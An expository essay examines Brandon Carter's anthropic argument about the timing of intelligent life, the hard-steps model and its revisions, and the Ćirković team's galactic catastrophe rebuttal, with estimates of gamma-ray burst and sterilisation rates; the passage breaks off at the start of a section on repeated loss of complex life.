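# Galactic punctuated equilibrium as a rebuttal of Carter's anthropic argument

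## Carter's inference from the timing of our appearance

The physicist Brandon Carter used the date when intelligent life appeared on Earth to infer how common such life is elsewhere. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), he concluded that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, so most habitable planets never produce it. Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević replied in *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009) that catastrophes across the Galaxy may have repeatedly restarted evolution, in which case intelligence could appear late and still be common.

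Carter's argument uses three lengths of time. The habitable lifetime, T, is how long a planet can support complex life. Carter equated it with the stable, hydrogen-burning lifetime of the star, which for the Sun is about 10 Gyr (1 Gyr is a billion years). The arrival time, t_e, is how long intelligence took to appear on Earth, about 4.5 Gyr. The expected evolution time, t_b, is the average time evolution would need to produce intelligence if conditions stayed favourable indefinitely. Astronomers can calculate T and geologists can measure t_e, but nobody can work out t_b from first principles, so Carter tries to infer it from the other two.

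### The three options

T and t_e agree within a factor of about two, and Carter thought nobody should take this for granted. Stars last a long time because gravity is weak, while evolution is slow because living things are complicated. If the two processes are unrelated, evolution might have taken a thousandth of the Sun's lifetime, or a million times as long. At the short end of this range, Carter estimated that strong selection in a large population can bring about major changes in less than 100,000 years, and that the evolution of humans took tens of thousands of times longer than it would have if selection had pushed steadily in our direction.

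So t_b could be much shorter than T, about equal to it, or much longer.

If it is much shorter, intelligence should have appeared early, and we should find ourselves on a young Earth orbiting a young Sun. We don't, so a defender of this option has to say that something delayed us. Carter rejects the option because he finds it "hard to think of any particular reason" for a great delay. He gives no other support and does not rule out possible causes one by one, which makes this the natural step to challenge. Ćirković and colleagues propose a Galaxy-wide cause of delay, while *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that Earth's own environment controlled the timing.

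If t_b is about equal to T, the timing of our appearance needs no further explanation, but we would still have to explain why the two are so close. Carter sets this option aside in advance as much less plausible than the other two, and would return to it only if good evidence turned up against both. To see roughly how unlikely it is, suppose t_b could lie anywhere between 100,000 years and a billion billion years, with each tenfold range equally likely. The probability that t_b falls within a factor of two of T is then less than 5%.

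A t_b much longer than T makes our existence a fluke, so at first it seems the worst of the options. Carter answers that we could not have observed anything else. An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because observers exist only where certain things have already happened. Carter introduces the idea with a barn that is losing wheat. The farmer suspects either mice or rats, sets a trap, and catches a mouse. This would count in favour of mice, except that the trap is a mousetrap and could not have held a rat.

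Our view of evolution has the same defect. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, however few those are, and they all appeared before T because nothing could appear later. They should not expect to have appeared very early either, since that would have taken even more luck. Such observers would therefore typically see a t_e of the same order as T. When the astronomer William McCrea asked about this deadline after Carter's lecture, Carter replied by imagining a universe in which favourable conditions never end. Most of its civilisations would appear far later than ours did, so 4.5 Gyr would be an extremely early date.

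### One random step

The arithmetic is simplest if intelligence on a young planet depends on a single random event that has the same chance of happening in every million years. The chance that the event has not happened after a time t is then e^(−t/t_b). This calculation uses T = 5.5 Gyr, which is closer to modern estimates than Carter's 10 Gyr.

If t_b is 0.1 Gyr, the chance that observers have still not appeared after 4.5 Gyr is e^−45, or about 3 in 10^20. No selection effect can make our late appearance likely in this case, because observers would appear early on practically every planet.

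With t_b at 100 Gyr, a planet has about a 5% chance of success within 5.5 Gyr. But about 18% of the planets that succeed in that time do so after 4.5 Gyr, so a date like ours is unremarkable.

Raising t_b further, to a million Gyr, hardly changes the 18%. On planets where intelligence evolves in time, its arrival dates are spread almost evenly over the available period, and the final 1 Gyr is 1/5.5 of that period. We therefore cannot use the date of our arrival to distinguish an expected evolution time of 100 Gyr from one of a million Gyr, although intelligence would be far more common in the first case. At 100 Gyr, one habitable planet in twenty produces it, which would mean a great many intelligent species in a galaxy with billions of such planets. Carter's conclusion that civilisations are "exceedingly rare" holds only if t_b exceeds T by a huge factor. He recognised this, and remarked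 that a factor of 10^10 would be enough to make us alone in the Galaxy even with a single improbable step. He called such a factor "by no means implausible", given how little anyone knows about the rates, but this is a judgement about biology that does not follow from the timing.

By the same calculation, the evidence barely counts against the middle option, a t_b close to T. If t_b is 5 Gyr, 11% of successful planets succeed after 4.5 Gyr, not far below 18%. Carter's case against this option therefore rests almost entirely on such a coincidence being unlikely before the evidence is considered.

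### Hard steps

Evolution went through many stages before producing us, and most of them may have been bound to happen given a few hundred million years. Carter's argument concerns the hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions necessary for intelligence whose expected waiting time exceeds the habitable lifetime. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, explains the idea with dice. A player with hundreds of throws can easily get two sixes in a row, but for a player with only a dozen throws it is a hard step, with a chance of about one in four.

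When a hard step's expected waiting time is much longer than a planet's habitable lifetime T, the chance of completing it within T is close to T divided by that waiting time. The chance of completing a chain of n hard steps is proportional to the product of n such fractions, so it grows as T^n. Doubling T doubles the chance if there is one hard step, and multiplies it by 32 if there are five. With more hard steps, a larger share of the successes also comes near the end of the habitable lifetime. Of the planets that complete five hard steps within 5.5 Gyr, 63% finish in the last 1 Gyr, compared with 18% for a single step.

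On the lucky planets, the steps also tend to be evenly spaced, much like n points placed at random on a line of length T. The expected date of step k is kT/(n+1). This doesn't depend on how hard each step is, so a step with an expected wait of 100 Gyr and one with an expected wait of 100 million Gyr take the same time on average on these planets. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, stresses that these average dates hold whatever the absolute probabilities of the steps, provided that all of them are small.

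The final step therefore has an expected date of nT/(n+1), which leaves T/(n+1) afterwards. If the final step was the emergence of intelligence, and if Earth is an average case among lucky planets, then n equals t_e divided by the time remaining. With T at 10 Gyr, this gives 4.5/5.5, or about 0.8, which rounds to one step.

In 1983 Carter allowed for one or two critical steps, and the low number surprised him. He had the impression from the fossil record of steady progress, with an important advance every 100 million years or so, and had expected n to be several tens. He suggested that the climate might turn hostile well before the Sun burned out, in which case his estimate of T was too long and his estimate of n too small. But he preferred to believe that most of the apparent advances, such as the placenta, were not necessary for a civilisation.

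Climate modelling has since favoured the shorter T. As the Sun ages, it brightens and warms the Earth. Silicate rocks then weather faster, which draws carbon dioxide out of the air. Land plants eventually die from lack of carbon dioxide or from heat, billions of years before the Sun leaves its stable phase. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, trace the estimates back to James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield, who in 1982 gave plant life only another 0.1 Gyr. Carter did not cite them, but their figure would have produced his several tens of steps. In 1992, Ken Caldeira and James Kasting lengthened the estimate to 0.9 Gyr after accounting for plants that tolerate much less carbon dioxide, and most later work stayed near that value.

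As Watson recounts, cutting T from 10 Gyr to 5 or 6 Gyr raised the estimated number of hard steps from one to between three and six. The estimate is the 4.5 Gyr before our arrival divided by the time remaining after it, which is 1.5 Gyr if T is 6 Gyr, giving three steps, and 0.75 Gyr if T is 5.25 Gyr, giving six. In 2007 Carter revised his figure to between four and eight, with five or six as the best fit. He also found support in the fossil record. Photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and humans appeared at intervals of between 0.6 and 1.3 Gyr, about as evenly as the model requires, and the average interval of 0.8 Gyr is close to the 1 Gyr he assumed was left. This is suggestive, but the history of life includes so many transitions that it is easy to select a few that are evenly spaced.

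The newest estimates give the biosphere a longer future, which lowers n again. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, used recent data suggesting that weathering responds only weakly to temperature. In their model, carbon dioxide stops falling and for a time rises, so land plants last until heat kills them 1.6 to 1.86 Gyr from now. If weathering instead responds strongly to temperature, plants in the same model can die out in little more than 0.5 Gyr. Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a three-dimensional climate model and found that the simpler models behind most earlier work exaggerate the warming from a brighter Sun. They estimate that plants will last another 1.35 Gyr if they starve at the conventional limit of 10 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and 1.87 Gyr if they survive until the average temperature passes 65 °C. Strong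 seafloor weathering, which also removes carbon dioxide, could shorten the longest of these futures, but *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) concludes that the biosphere will likely last at least another 1 Gyr.

| Estimate | Time remaining (Gyr) | T (Gyr) | n, with t_e at 4.5 Gyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelock and Whitfield, 1982 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 45 |
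| Carter, 1983 | 5.5 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Caldeira and Kasting, 1992 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 5 |
| Graham and colleagues, 2024 | 1.6–1.86 | 6.1–6.4 | 2.8–2.4 |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026 | 1.35–1.87 | 5.9–6.4 | 3.3–2.4 |

Two or three hard steps now look like a better estimate than five or six. Carter allowed for this in 2007, writing that two steps would be more likely if the remaining time were 2 Gyr or more. All these estimates are uncertain because they rest on a single planet and arrival times in the model can vary widely around the average. Fewer hard steps would not necessarily make intelligence common either. Graham and colleagues point out that a hard step can be arbitrarily improbable, so even one could make us the only intelligent life.

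### A Bayesian version

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) give the fullest modern statement of the argument in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. They fix a list of transitions and ask how long each should be expected to take, rather than assuming that the steps are hard and asking how many there were. They list four transitions: the origin of life, cells with nuclei (eukaryotes), sexual reproduction, and human intelligence. They leave out multicellular life because it seems to have arisen more than 40 times and so cannot be very improbable.

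Their method is Bayesian, so it starts with a spread of beliefs, called the prior, and updates it with data. The prior for each expected waiting time runs from 10^−14 Gyr, about the time a fast bacterium takes to divide, to 10^10 Gyr, and gives every power of ten equal weight. It includes very long waits because a transition might need a rare combination of parts. For example, a chain of 300 amino acids has more than 10^285 possible shapes, and before life began there was no natural selection to guide the search. The data are the dates of the transitions, such as 3.8 Gyr ago for life and 1.8 Gyr ago for eukaryotes, within a habitable window of about 5.2 Gyr. To allow for the observation selection effect, the calculation divides the probability of these dates by the probability that all four transitions happen before the window closes.

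As in the single-step example, the dates rule out waiting times much shorter than those in the fossil record, but they never rule out long ones. This is because the probability of the observed dates approaches a positive constant as the waiting times grow without limit.

The four-transition prior puts 18% of its weight on rates that would give a planet like Earth a better than 1% chance of producing intelligence. Updating on the data reduces this to 0.03% and puts about 89% of the weight on odds worse than 1 in 10^24, which would make a second civilisation in the observable universe unlikely.

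The evidence accounts for the shift away from fast rates, but the extreme rarity comes largely from the prior, since the dates fit a wait of 1,000 Gyr and a wait of a billion Gyr equally well. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and ask how far one would have to lower the ceiling on waiting times to escape the conclusion. With four transitions, the ceiling would have to be about 16 Gyr, roughly three times the habitable window, to give even a 10% probability that the chance of intelligence is better than 10%. They regard such a ceiling as unreasonably low given how little biologists know about these transitions. This argument will do little to persuade someone who thinks that evolution produces such transitions fairly reliably.

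The result could also be overturned by finding a second, independent origin of life, or signs of life within 5 Myr (million years) of the Earth becoming habitable. Either would show that the origin of life is not extremely improbable. Finding eukaryotes as early as 3 Gyr ago would not be enough. Under the model, planets around red dwarfs, small stars that can burn for a trillion years, should produce the overwhelming majority of observers, because the chance of success grows as T^n. Yet we orbit the Sun. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that something must make red dwarf planets less habitable by a factor of more than 10,000, and they offer this as a test of the model.

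A deeper objection concerns the selection effect itself. Under the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning about one's own existence, the fact that we exist favours theories with more observers. If the rule is adopted, the calculation favours fast rates and common intelligence instead. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject the rule because it would make an enormous or infinite universe all but certain before any astronomical observation. That is a real drawback, but the dispute over the rule is unsettled, and their conclusion depends on rejecting it.

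They also relax the assumption that each transition is equally likely at all times. In one variant, intelligence can't evolve before land vertebrates, and land vertebrates can't evolve before there is oxygen. Faster rates then get more weight, but over 60% of the weight still falls on odds worse than 1 in 10^12. They accept that a changing rate of catastrophes might also have altered the odds over time, citing Ćirković and colleagues, but they don't model this. They argue that any such alternative has to explain why eukaryotes and the other transitions took so long, as well as why intelligence did.

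## The 2009 rebuttal and its model of a Galaxy with catastrophes

Carter rejected a short expected evolution time because he could think of nothing that would have delayed us. Ćirković and colleagues answer that catastrophes could have delayed us. They favour neocatastrophism, the hypothesis that Galaxy-wide catastrophes held back complex life until recently and have become rarer with time. If this is right, t_b could be short even though we appeared on a middle-aged planet, and many other planets could be producing intelligence at about the same time.

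They argue only that Carter has given no good reason to doubt that extraterrestrial intelligence exists, and they call the question of whether it does "completely open". They set aside Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no trace of other civilisations if there are many of them. They also set aside Carter's estimate of the number of hard steps, except in a footnote suggesting that the estimate would lose much of its support if his main argument failed.

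Carter measured T by the star's stable lifetime. Ćirković and colleagues instead ask how long a planet stays continuously habitable, and a catastrophe can end one such period and begin another. If evolution needs 1 Gyr without interruption and catastrophes strike at random, every 100 Myr on average, fewer than 1% of planets would get a long enough gap, even in 10 Gyr.

### Other objections to Carter

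Ćirković and colleagues quote at length Wilson's 1994 objection that t_b is an average and that one case tells us little about an average, especially when the case is our own and so not a random one. Before we could rule out a t_b much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we would need many examples of evolution on other planets, or a much better theory of how fast life evolves.

This is only partly right, because a single date can exclude some values of an average even though it cannot measure the average. Our late arrival, for example, all but rules out a t_b of 0.1 Gyr unless the chance of success changed over time. Keeping such a short t_b therefore requires an explanation for that change. Catastrophes would be one, so Wilson's objection depends on something like the 2009 proposal.

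Wilson also thought it surprising, on Carter's own theory, that we appeared well before the end of the Sun's stable life. With one hard step this is not surprising, since 45% of the planets that succeed within 10 Gyr do so in the first 4.5 Gyr. With five hard steps only 2% do, which is why Carter's long estimate of T led him to so few steps. If T is 5.5 Gyr, the figure for five steps rises to 37%.

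In 1999 Livio, in *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?*, questioned the assumption that evolution and the lifetimes of stars are unrelated. Ultraviolet light kills cells, so life may have been unable to spread to land until the atmosphere had enough ozone to block it. Ozone forms from oxygen, and in Livio's example starlight releases the first oxygen by splitting water vapour. A star that emits less ultraviolet therefore takes longer to make the land safe, and such stars also live longer. From standard relations between the masses, sizes and brightnesses of stars, Livio derived roughly

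t_land / T ≈ 0.4 × (T / T_Sun)^1.7

where t_land is the time until life can live on land and T is the lifetime of the star. For the Sun this gives about 4 Gyr. A star with half the Sun's lifetime would have safe land after only 0.6 Gyr, while a star that lasts 1.7 times as long as the Sun would burn out just as the land became safe. Long-lived stars outnumber short-lived ones, so most of the planets where life reaches the land should be ones where it does so fairly late in the star's life. The match between t_e and T would then be ordinary, and it would tell us nothing about how rare intelligence is.

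Livio offered this to show that such a relation could exist, and did not consider it a realistic model. He acknowledged that Carter's argument applies again if the relation holds only very loosely. The model also concerns land life and leaves open how long intelligence takes to evolve after that. But it gives a reason why t_b might be about equal to T, which Carter had set aside as too much of a coincidence.

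Ćirković and colleagues defend that option too, partly by arguing that coincidences are everywhere. They borrow an example from the cosmologist James Peebles, who noticed that his body's power output per kilogram was close to the maximum for a star. Anyone who compares enough quantities will find such matches, but that doesn't mean a match was likely between the two quantities Carter compared. Without a link between them such as Livio's, the probability of less than 5% worked out earlier is still a fair rough estimate.

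McCabe and Lucas (2011), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Life in the Galaxy*, respond to Carter differently. They suggest that the earliest steps happened elsewhere in the Galaxy and that simple life then migrated to Earth. In that case, evolution could have started 6 to 8 Gyr ago, before the Earth existed, and would have had time for more steps.

### The claim of a steady rise

The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler endorsed Carter's argument in their 1986 book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, where they wrote that "the probability of intelligence increases monotonically with time", meaning that it rises and never falls. Ćirković and colleagues treat this claim as the foundation of Carter's argument and spend much of their paper attacking it. They see in it the Victorian picture of life climbing a ladder with humans at the top, which biologists have long abandoned. They argue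 that nothing in the fossil record indicates that intelligence is inherently more probable today than it was in the mid-Cretaceous, when dinosaurs were alive. They also replace intelligence in the claim with a spiral shell whose pitch angle lies between 23° and 25°, a trait that hardly anyone would believe evolution was working towards.

This is a fair criticism of the ladder, but Carter's argument doesn't use one. His 1983 model requires only that each step have some chance of happening per unit of time. He wrote that natural selection favours immediate advantages and is not directed at any long-term goal. He also cited the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge, whose theory gives the 2009 paper its title, for the view that evolution proceeds by "fits and starts".

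If intelligence depends on one step with a constant chance, it is no more likely to appear in the next million years than in any earlier million. Only the probability that it has appeared at least once by a given date rises, just as someone who keeps rolling a die becomes more likely to have rolled a six. The same is true of the shell. Ćirković and colleagues accept this weaker claim, which is all Carter needs if there is only one step.

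He does also assume that the chance of each step stays roughly constant over billions of years, and that a step stays completed once evolution has taken it. Catastrophes could make both assumptions false. Whether they did is a question for astronomy and geology, and doesn't depend on whether evolution makes progress.

### A Galaxy that grows safer

Ćirković and colleagues use four diagrams to show what changes when conditions are not steady. Each shows t_b alongside the risk of extinction over time, which is close to zero except for sudden spikes. In (a) and (b), the spacing of the spikes stays the same. In (a), t_b is longer than the gaps between spikes, so evolution almost never has time to finish, which corresponds to Carter's conclusion. In (b), t_b is shorter than the gaps, which is the possibility he rejected. The spikes become more frequent in (c) and rarer in (d), so whether evolution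 has time to finish depends on the date. A planet could be in situation (a) for billions of years and then move into (b).

They think (d) is closest to the real Galaxy, and they give the early Earth as a small-scale illustration. Life may have arisen several times while large asteroids were still striking the planet, and the impacts may have wiped it out each time. If so, life might need just 10 to 100 Myr to form, and the date of the oldest surviving life would indicate when the impacts became rare.

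They suggest gamma-ray bursts as a cause that could act across the whole Galaxy. These are brief, narrowly beamed explosions from collapsing massive stars or merging neutron stars, and they can damage atmospheres thousands of light years away. In *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence* (1999), Annis proposed that such bursts had prevented other civilisations from arising earlier.

The calculation starts from the about 300 bursts that astronomers observed each year. Dividing these among about a billion galaxies gives one burst per galaxy every 3 Myr, averaged over the history of the universe. Because star formation has declined, Annis let the burst rate fall exponentially with a time constant of 2.5 Gyr. At that rate of decline, a galaxy like ours would have had a burst about every 3 Myr ten billion years ago and would have one about every 220 Myr today.

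Annis then explicitly assumed that every burst kills most land life throughout the Galaxy. The gamma rays would not reach the ground, but they might destroy enough ozone to let in lethal ultraviolet light. The next section covers later estimates of the burst rate and the damage. From the history of life on Earth, Annis estimated that intelligence would take about 200 Myr to evolve again after a burst, with about 100 Myr for sufficiently complex land animals to evolve and another 100 Myr for one of them to become intelligent.

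The two timescales now match, and Annis thought this was why we exist at this point in the Galaxy's history. When random bursts come every 20 Myr on average, only about one gap in 20,000 lasts at least 200 Myr. When they come every 220 Myr, 40% of the gaps do. In Annis's model, the average gap takes about 6 Gyr to lengthen this much. Annis compared the effect to a phase transition, as when water cools gradually but turns to ice once it passes a threshold. The Galaxy would go from having almost no intelligent life to being full of it. Other galaxies may need a different explanation, since *Life-hostile conditions in the early universe can increase the present-day odds* (2017) argues that a hostile early period cannot by itself account for their silence.

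A declining rate of bursts would also synchronise life on different planets. The radiation crosses the Galaxy in tens of thousands of years, a very short time in evolution, so every planet that a burst affects starts again at almost the same moment, whatever its age. During the first long gap, planets where evolution needs 150 Myr all finish together, and those that need 160 Myr finish 10 Myr later. *Are Biological and Astrophysical Timescales Truly Uncorrelated?* (Dragićević and Ćirković 2003), an early sketch of the argument, used the term "spoiling correlation" for any link between biological and astronomical timescales that stops us from treating them as independent random numbers.

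However, Annis's bursts reset only life on land. Animals have lived on land for about 400 Myr, less than a tenth of the time intelligence took to appear on Earth. Killing them repeatedly could delay intelligence, but it would not explain why land had no animals for the first 4 Gyr. To make t_b much shorter than T, catastrophes would have to return evolution to a far earlier stage, such as single-celled life. Ćirković and colleagues also list other possible causes of catastrophes, including comet impacts and changes of climate as the Sun passes through the Galaxy's spiral arms, and point out that the risks would add up.

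### The simulation

To see what such catastrophes would do, Ćirković and colleagues simulated a galaxy with a million habitable planets, all of the same age, over 12 Gyr. Each planet has a t_b drawn at random between 10^8 and 10^16 years, with every tenfold range equally likely. Bursts occur at random, and their rate falls exponentially with a time constant of 5 Gyr. *Astrobiological Landscape and Neocatastrophism*, a later review by two of the team (Ćirković and Vukotić 2009), gives the number of bursts as 200, which works out at one every 23 Myr at first and one every 250 Myr by the end. At each burst, every planet has a probability Q of a reset, which in this model returns evolution to its starting point, before life. The program counts the planets that have produced intelligence at least once.

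When Q is low, few planets lose their progress and the count behaves much as it would without catastrophes. When Q is close to 1, the count rises in steps separated by plateaus of about 1 Gyr, because nearly all planets start again at every burst and a planet can succeed only in a gap longer than its own t_b. If each planet keeps the same t_b throughout, most of those that can succeed within 300 Myr do so in the first gap of that length. The count then hardly changes until a longer gap occurs.

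Ćirković and colleagues compare these plateaus to punctuated equilibrium, a theory Eldredge and Gould proposed in 1972. According to the theory, species stay much the same for long periods until others abruptly replace them, which is why the fossil record seems to stop and start. Ćirković and colleagues call the analogy loose. It concerns the shape of the curve and gives no independent evidence that the Galaxy behaves this way.

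The simulation's inputs already make intelligence common, so its results don't show that it is. The range for t_b covers eight powers of ten, and 26% of planets get a value below 12 Gyr. Without any catastrophes, about 260,000 of the million planets would therefore produce intelligence in time. Even if every burst reset every planet, many would still succeed, because the longest gap between bursts would typically be around 0.5 Gyr and 9% of planets have a shorter t_b.

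Giving equal weight to every power of ten is a reasonable way to express ignorance about a single number. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did this in their prior, but for rates that all Earth-like planets share. The simulation instead gives each planet its own t_b, which turns uncertainty about biology into real differences between planets and guarantees that some planets are fast. If t_b were 100 Gyr everywhere, no planet in the simulation would succeed, with or without bursts.

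The simulation also changes the meaning of t_b. For Carter it is the average length of a random wait, while in the simulation it is a fixed countdown that a reset starts over. This matters because catastrophes can cause long delays only if they undo progress that evolution has made. If evolution were waiting for a single random event with a constant chance, a planet that had waited 3 Gyr would be no closer to it than one that had just started, so a reset would delay the event only by the time the planet took to become habitable again.

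The simulation shows that severe resets make the histories of different planets resemble one another. Vukotić and Ćirković (2007), in *On the Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology*, argue that this is enough to undermine Carter, because they take him to assume that planets develop independently. Yet Carter reasons from the date of our appearance on one planet. A delay on Earth alone would damage his argument as much as a delay everywhere, and even perfect synchronisation would not damage it if t_b were long on every planet. Synchronisation bears instead on whether any other civilisations would be about as old as ours.

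### Other versions of the model

The 2007 paper describes a related simulation that gives planets a realistic spread of ages and makes t_b equally likely to take any value up to 10^16 years, instead of giving each power of ten equal weight. Nearly all planets then get a t_b far longer than the age of the Galaxy, and only about one in a million could produce intelligence within 12 Gyr. Plateaus still appear when Q is 0.99, and one of them includes the present age of the Solar System. Since the plateaus appear whether a quarter of all planets can produce intelligence or only a millionth, we cannot use them to tell how common intelligence is.

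A third version adds the limited lifetimes of stars. In this version, Earth is among the first planets to produce intelligence, and the number of other such planets rises suddenly within about 1 Gyr from now. But it takes its values of t_b from the range of lifetimes of Sun-like stars, so it assumes from the start that t_b is about equal to T. Ćirković and Vukotić call quantitative predictions a "major drawback" of all three models, chiefly because so many inputs are uncertain.

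In *Astrobiological Complexity with Probabilistic Cellular Automata*, Vukotić and Ćirković (2012) later built a more detailed model. They divided the part of the Galaxy best suited to life into a flat grid. Each cell contains no life, simple life, complex life or a technological civilisation, and its state can change every 1 Myr. This lets them distinguish catastrophes that sterilise a planet from those that return complex life to simple life. They based the speed of evolution on Earth's history, allowing about 1 Gyr for life to begin, 3 Gyr for it to become complex and 0.6 Gyr more for a civilisation. As before, these inputs make it possible for an ordinary planet to develop intelligence.

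On average over ten runs, simple life ends up the most widespread kind. Civilisations first appear in significant numbers about 3 Gyr ago, so our civilisation is not among the first in this model. Civilisations occupy only a small part of the Galaxy today, which Vukotić and Ćirković take as support for an explanation of Fermi's paradox based on catastrophes. That result also depends on their other assumptions, including that civilisations tend to collapse to simple life after about 20 Myr.

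They accept that nobody yet knows how strongly extinctions affect the long-term course of evolution. Even the largest known extinctions of the past 540 Myr did not return life on Earth to the stage before the Cambrian explosion, the rapid spread of animals at the start of that period.

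## What could have delayed intelligence on Earth

How far a catastrophe sets evolution back depends on what it kills. Sterilisation kills everything, including microbes, and returns the planet to the stage before life. The loss of complex surface life removes the animals and plants on land and in shallow water, so evolution has to continue from whatever lives deeper down. A mass extinction may kill most species, but enough survive for life to regain its variety within some tens of millions of years. The 2009 simulation uses sterilisation. Annis's model requires only the loss of complex land life, but across the whole Galaxy at once.

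### How a burst harms a planet

*The Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts on Extinction and Survivability* (Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz, 2026) divides the damage from a burst into three stages. In the first, gamma rays strike one side of the planet, typically for about a minute. A few metres of water stop them, and some land almost always lies on the sheltered side. Using maps of the continents over the past 540 Myr, Sade and colleagues calculate that the chance of a burst hitting at least 90% of the land never exceeded 6%.

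The second stage does most of the harm. The gamma rays split nitrogen molecules high in the atmosphere, and the freed atoms react with oxygen to form nitric oxide. This gas is a catalyst, so each molecule can destroy many ozone molecules. Winds carry it around the planet, so the sheltered side loses its ozone too. For up to a decade, strong ultraviolet light reaches the ground and the top layer of the sea, where it kills the plankton that feed much of the ocean. In the third stage, the ozone layer recovers and the surviving species spread out again.

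### How often bursts hit the Earth

Piran and Jimenez (2014), in *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe*, estimated how often dangerous gamma-ray bursts have hit the Earth. The most dangerous bursts come from collapsing massive stars, mainly in small galaxies with few heavy elements. Few stars in the Milky Way's disc formed in such conditions, so they cut the expected rate to a tenth. They still found a 50% chance that at least one burst delivered 100 kilojoules per square metre (kJ/m²) to the Earth in the past 500 million years. The table gives their results for these bursts at three levels of energy.

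| Energy reaching the Earth | Ozone lost | Chance in 0.5 Gyr | Chance in 1 Gyr | Chance in 5 Gyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kJ/m² | 68% | 95% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| 100 kJ/m² | 91% | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 1,000 kJ/m² | 98% | 4% | 7% | 25% |

Piran and Jimenez treat 100 kJ/m² as enough to cause a mass extinction, so the 50% figure refers to damage from which life recovers. They don't know whether such an event helps or hinders the evolution of complex life in the long run. A burst of 1,000 kJ/m² would be more likely to wipe out complex surface life, but the Earth has probably never had one.

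The ozone losses in the table may also be too high. *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood* (Barnes, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) cites the same atmospheric modelling as showing that a typical burst 6,500 light years away, delivering roughly 100 kJ/m², would destroy only about a third of the ozone.

GRB 221009A, a burst that reached the Earth in October 2022, suggests that dangerous bursts could be more common than this. It was more than ten times as bright as any other on record. Extrapolating from fainter bursts, astronomers expected one like it every 10,000 years, yet they had been watching for only about 50 years. Finke and Razzaque (2024), in *Is Gamma-ray Burst 221009A Really a Once-in-10,000 Year Event?*, propose that it belongs to a separate population with unusually narrow jets, which could produce one this bright every 200 years or so. Such a burst would deliver 100 kJ/m² from 100,000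 light years away, so it could threaten the Earth from almost anywhere in the Galaxy. A simple calculation gives one hit about every 100 Myr, and a more detailed calculation gives one about every 500 Myr. These figures again concern mass extinctions. They also rest on a single burst, and Finke and Razzaque expect that confirming the population exists would take more than a century of observation.

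The Ordovician extinction, which killed about 85% of marine species around 445 Myr ago, is the best candidate in the fossil record for an extinction caused by a gamma-ray burst. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) calls it "particularly compatible" with a burst but acknowledges that the cause is unproven. Lunar soil may preserve traces of the radiation that could settle the question. Even if a burst was responsible, the delay was short, because biodiversity returned to its earlier level in about 10 Myr, according to Barnes and colleagues.

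These rates apply to a single planet and don't imply that one burst strikes the whole Galaxy. Ćirković and colleagues cite a calculation that a burst can kill organisms with complex cells up to 46,000 light years away, and infer that one in the inner Galaxy would affect every planet suitable for complex life. But the energy travels in two narrow jets. If each jet extends 6° from its centre, a typical value, the pair covers about one part in 180 of the sky. The jets that Finke and Razzaque propose extend only 0.8° and cover about one part in 10,000. Bursts could therefore hit every planet eventually, but at different times. In the 2009 simulation, this corresponds to a reset probability Q below 0.01 for each burst, whereas the plateaus appear when Q is close to 1. Magnetic fields could bend a burst's cosmic rays towards planets outside the jets, but Piran and Jimenez expect this scattering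 to weaken the rays' effect.

### Sterilisation

Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017), in *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, asked what could kill every tardigrade, a tiny animal that tolerates extreme heat, cold and radiation. Deep water blocks radiation so well that the oceans would boil before the radiation killed the tardigrades at the bottom. A supernova could boil the oceans only from within 0.13 light years, about a thirtieth of the distance to the nearest star. A gamma-ray burst could boil them from up to 45 light years away if one of its jets pointed at the Earth.

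Sloan and colleagues put the chance of such a burst at about 3 in 10^10 per Gyr. This looks too low, because the burst rate they start from already counts only bursts that point at the observer, and they multiply it again by the chance that a jet points at the planet. Without that extra factor, their numbers give about 2 in a million per Gyr. They also estimate that asteroids large enough to boil the oceans strike at most 10^−5 times per Gyr. A smaller shock might trigger runaway warming that then boils the oceans, but they think this would still be very rare.

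Barnes and colleagues reach similar figures by adding catastrophes to a detailed simulation of how galaxies form. They assume that killing all life takes about a million times the energy needed for serious ozone loss. On that assumption, in a galaxy like the Milky Way, supernovae from collapsing massive stars sterilise a planet at a rate of about 10^−5 per Gyr, and gamma-ray bursts do so at about 10^−6 per Gyr. The 2009 simulation has one burst every 250 Myr even at its safest. If each burst sterilised nearly every planet, its sterilisation rate would be several hundred thousand times too high.

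The Galaxy became safer with time, as Ćirković and colleagues supposed. In the simulation by Barnes and colleagues, supernovae sterilised planets at a rate approaching one per Gyr when galaxies were young and dense. This was within the first 2 Gyr after the Big Bang, long before the Earth formed, so it cannot explain why intelligence took 4.5 Gyr to appear here. Barnes and colleagues also find that quasars, the bright centres of galaxies where black holes are swallowing gas, may have stripped the atmospheres from 5–30% of planets in galaxies at least as massive as ours. They suspect this is an overestimate, and such planets would stay uninhabitable anyway, so evolution there would end rather than restart.

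### Repeated loss of complex life

Bursts that leave microbes alive could still delay intelligence if they repeatedly killed the animals from which intelligence might evolve. Sade and colleagues test this by asking when a loss of ozone could have killed our ancestors.

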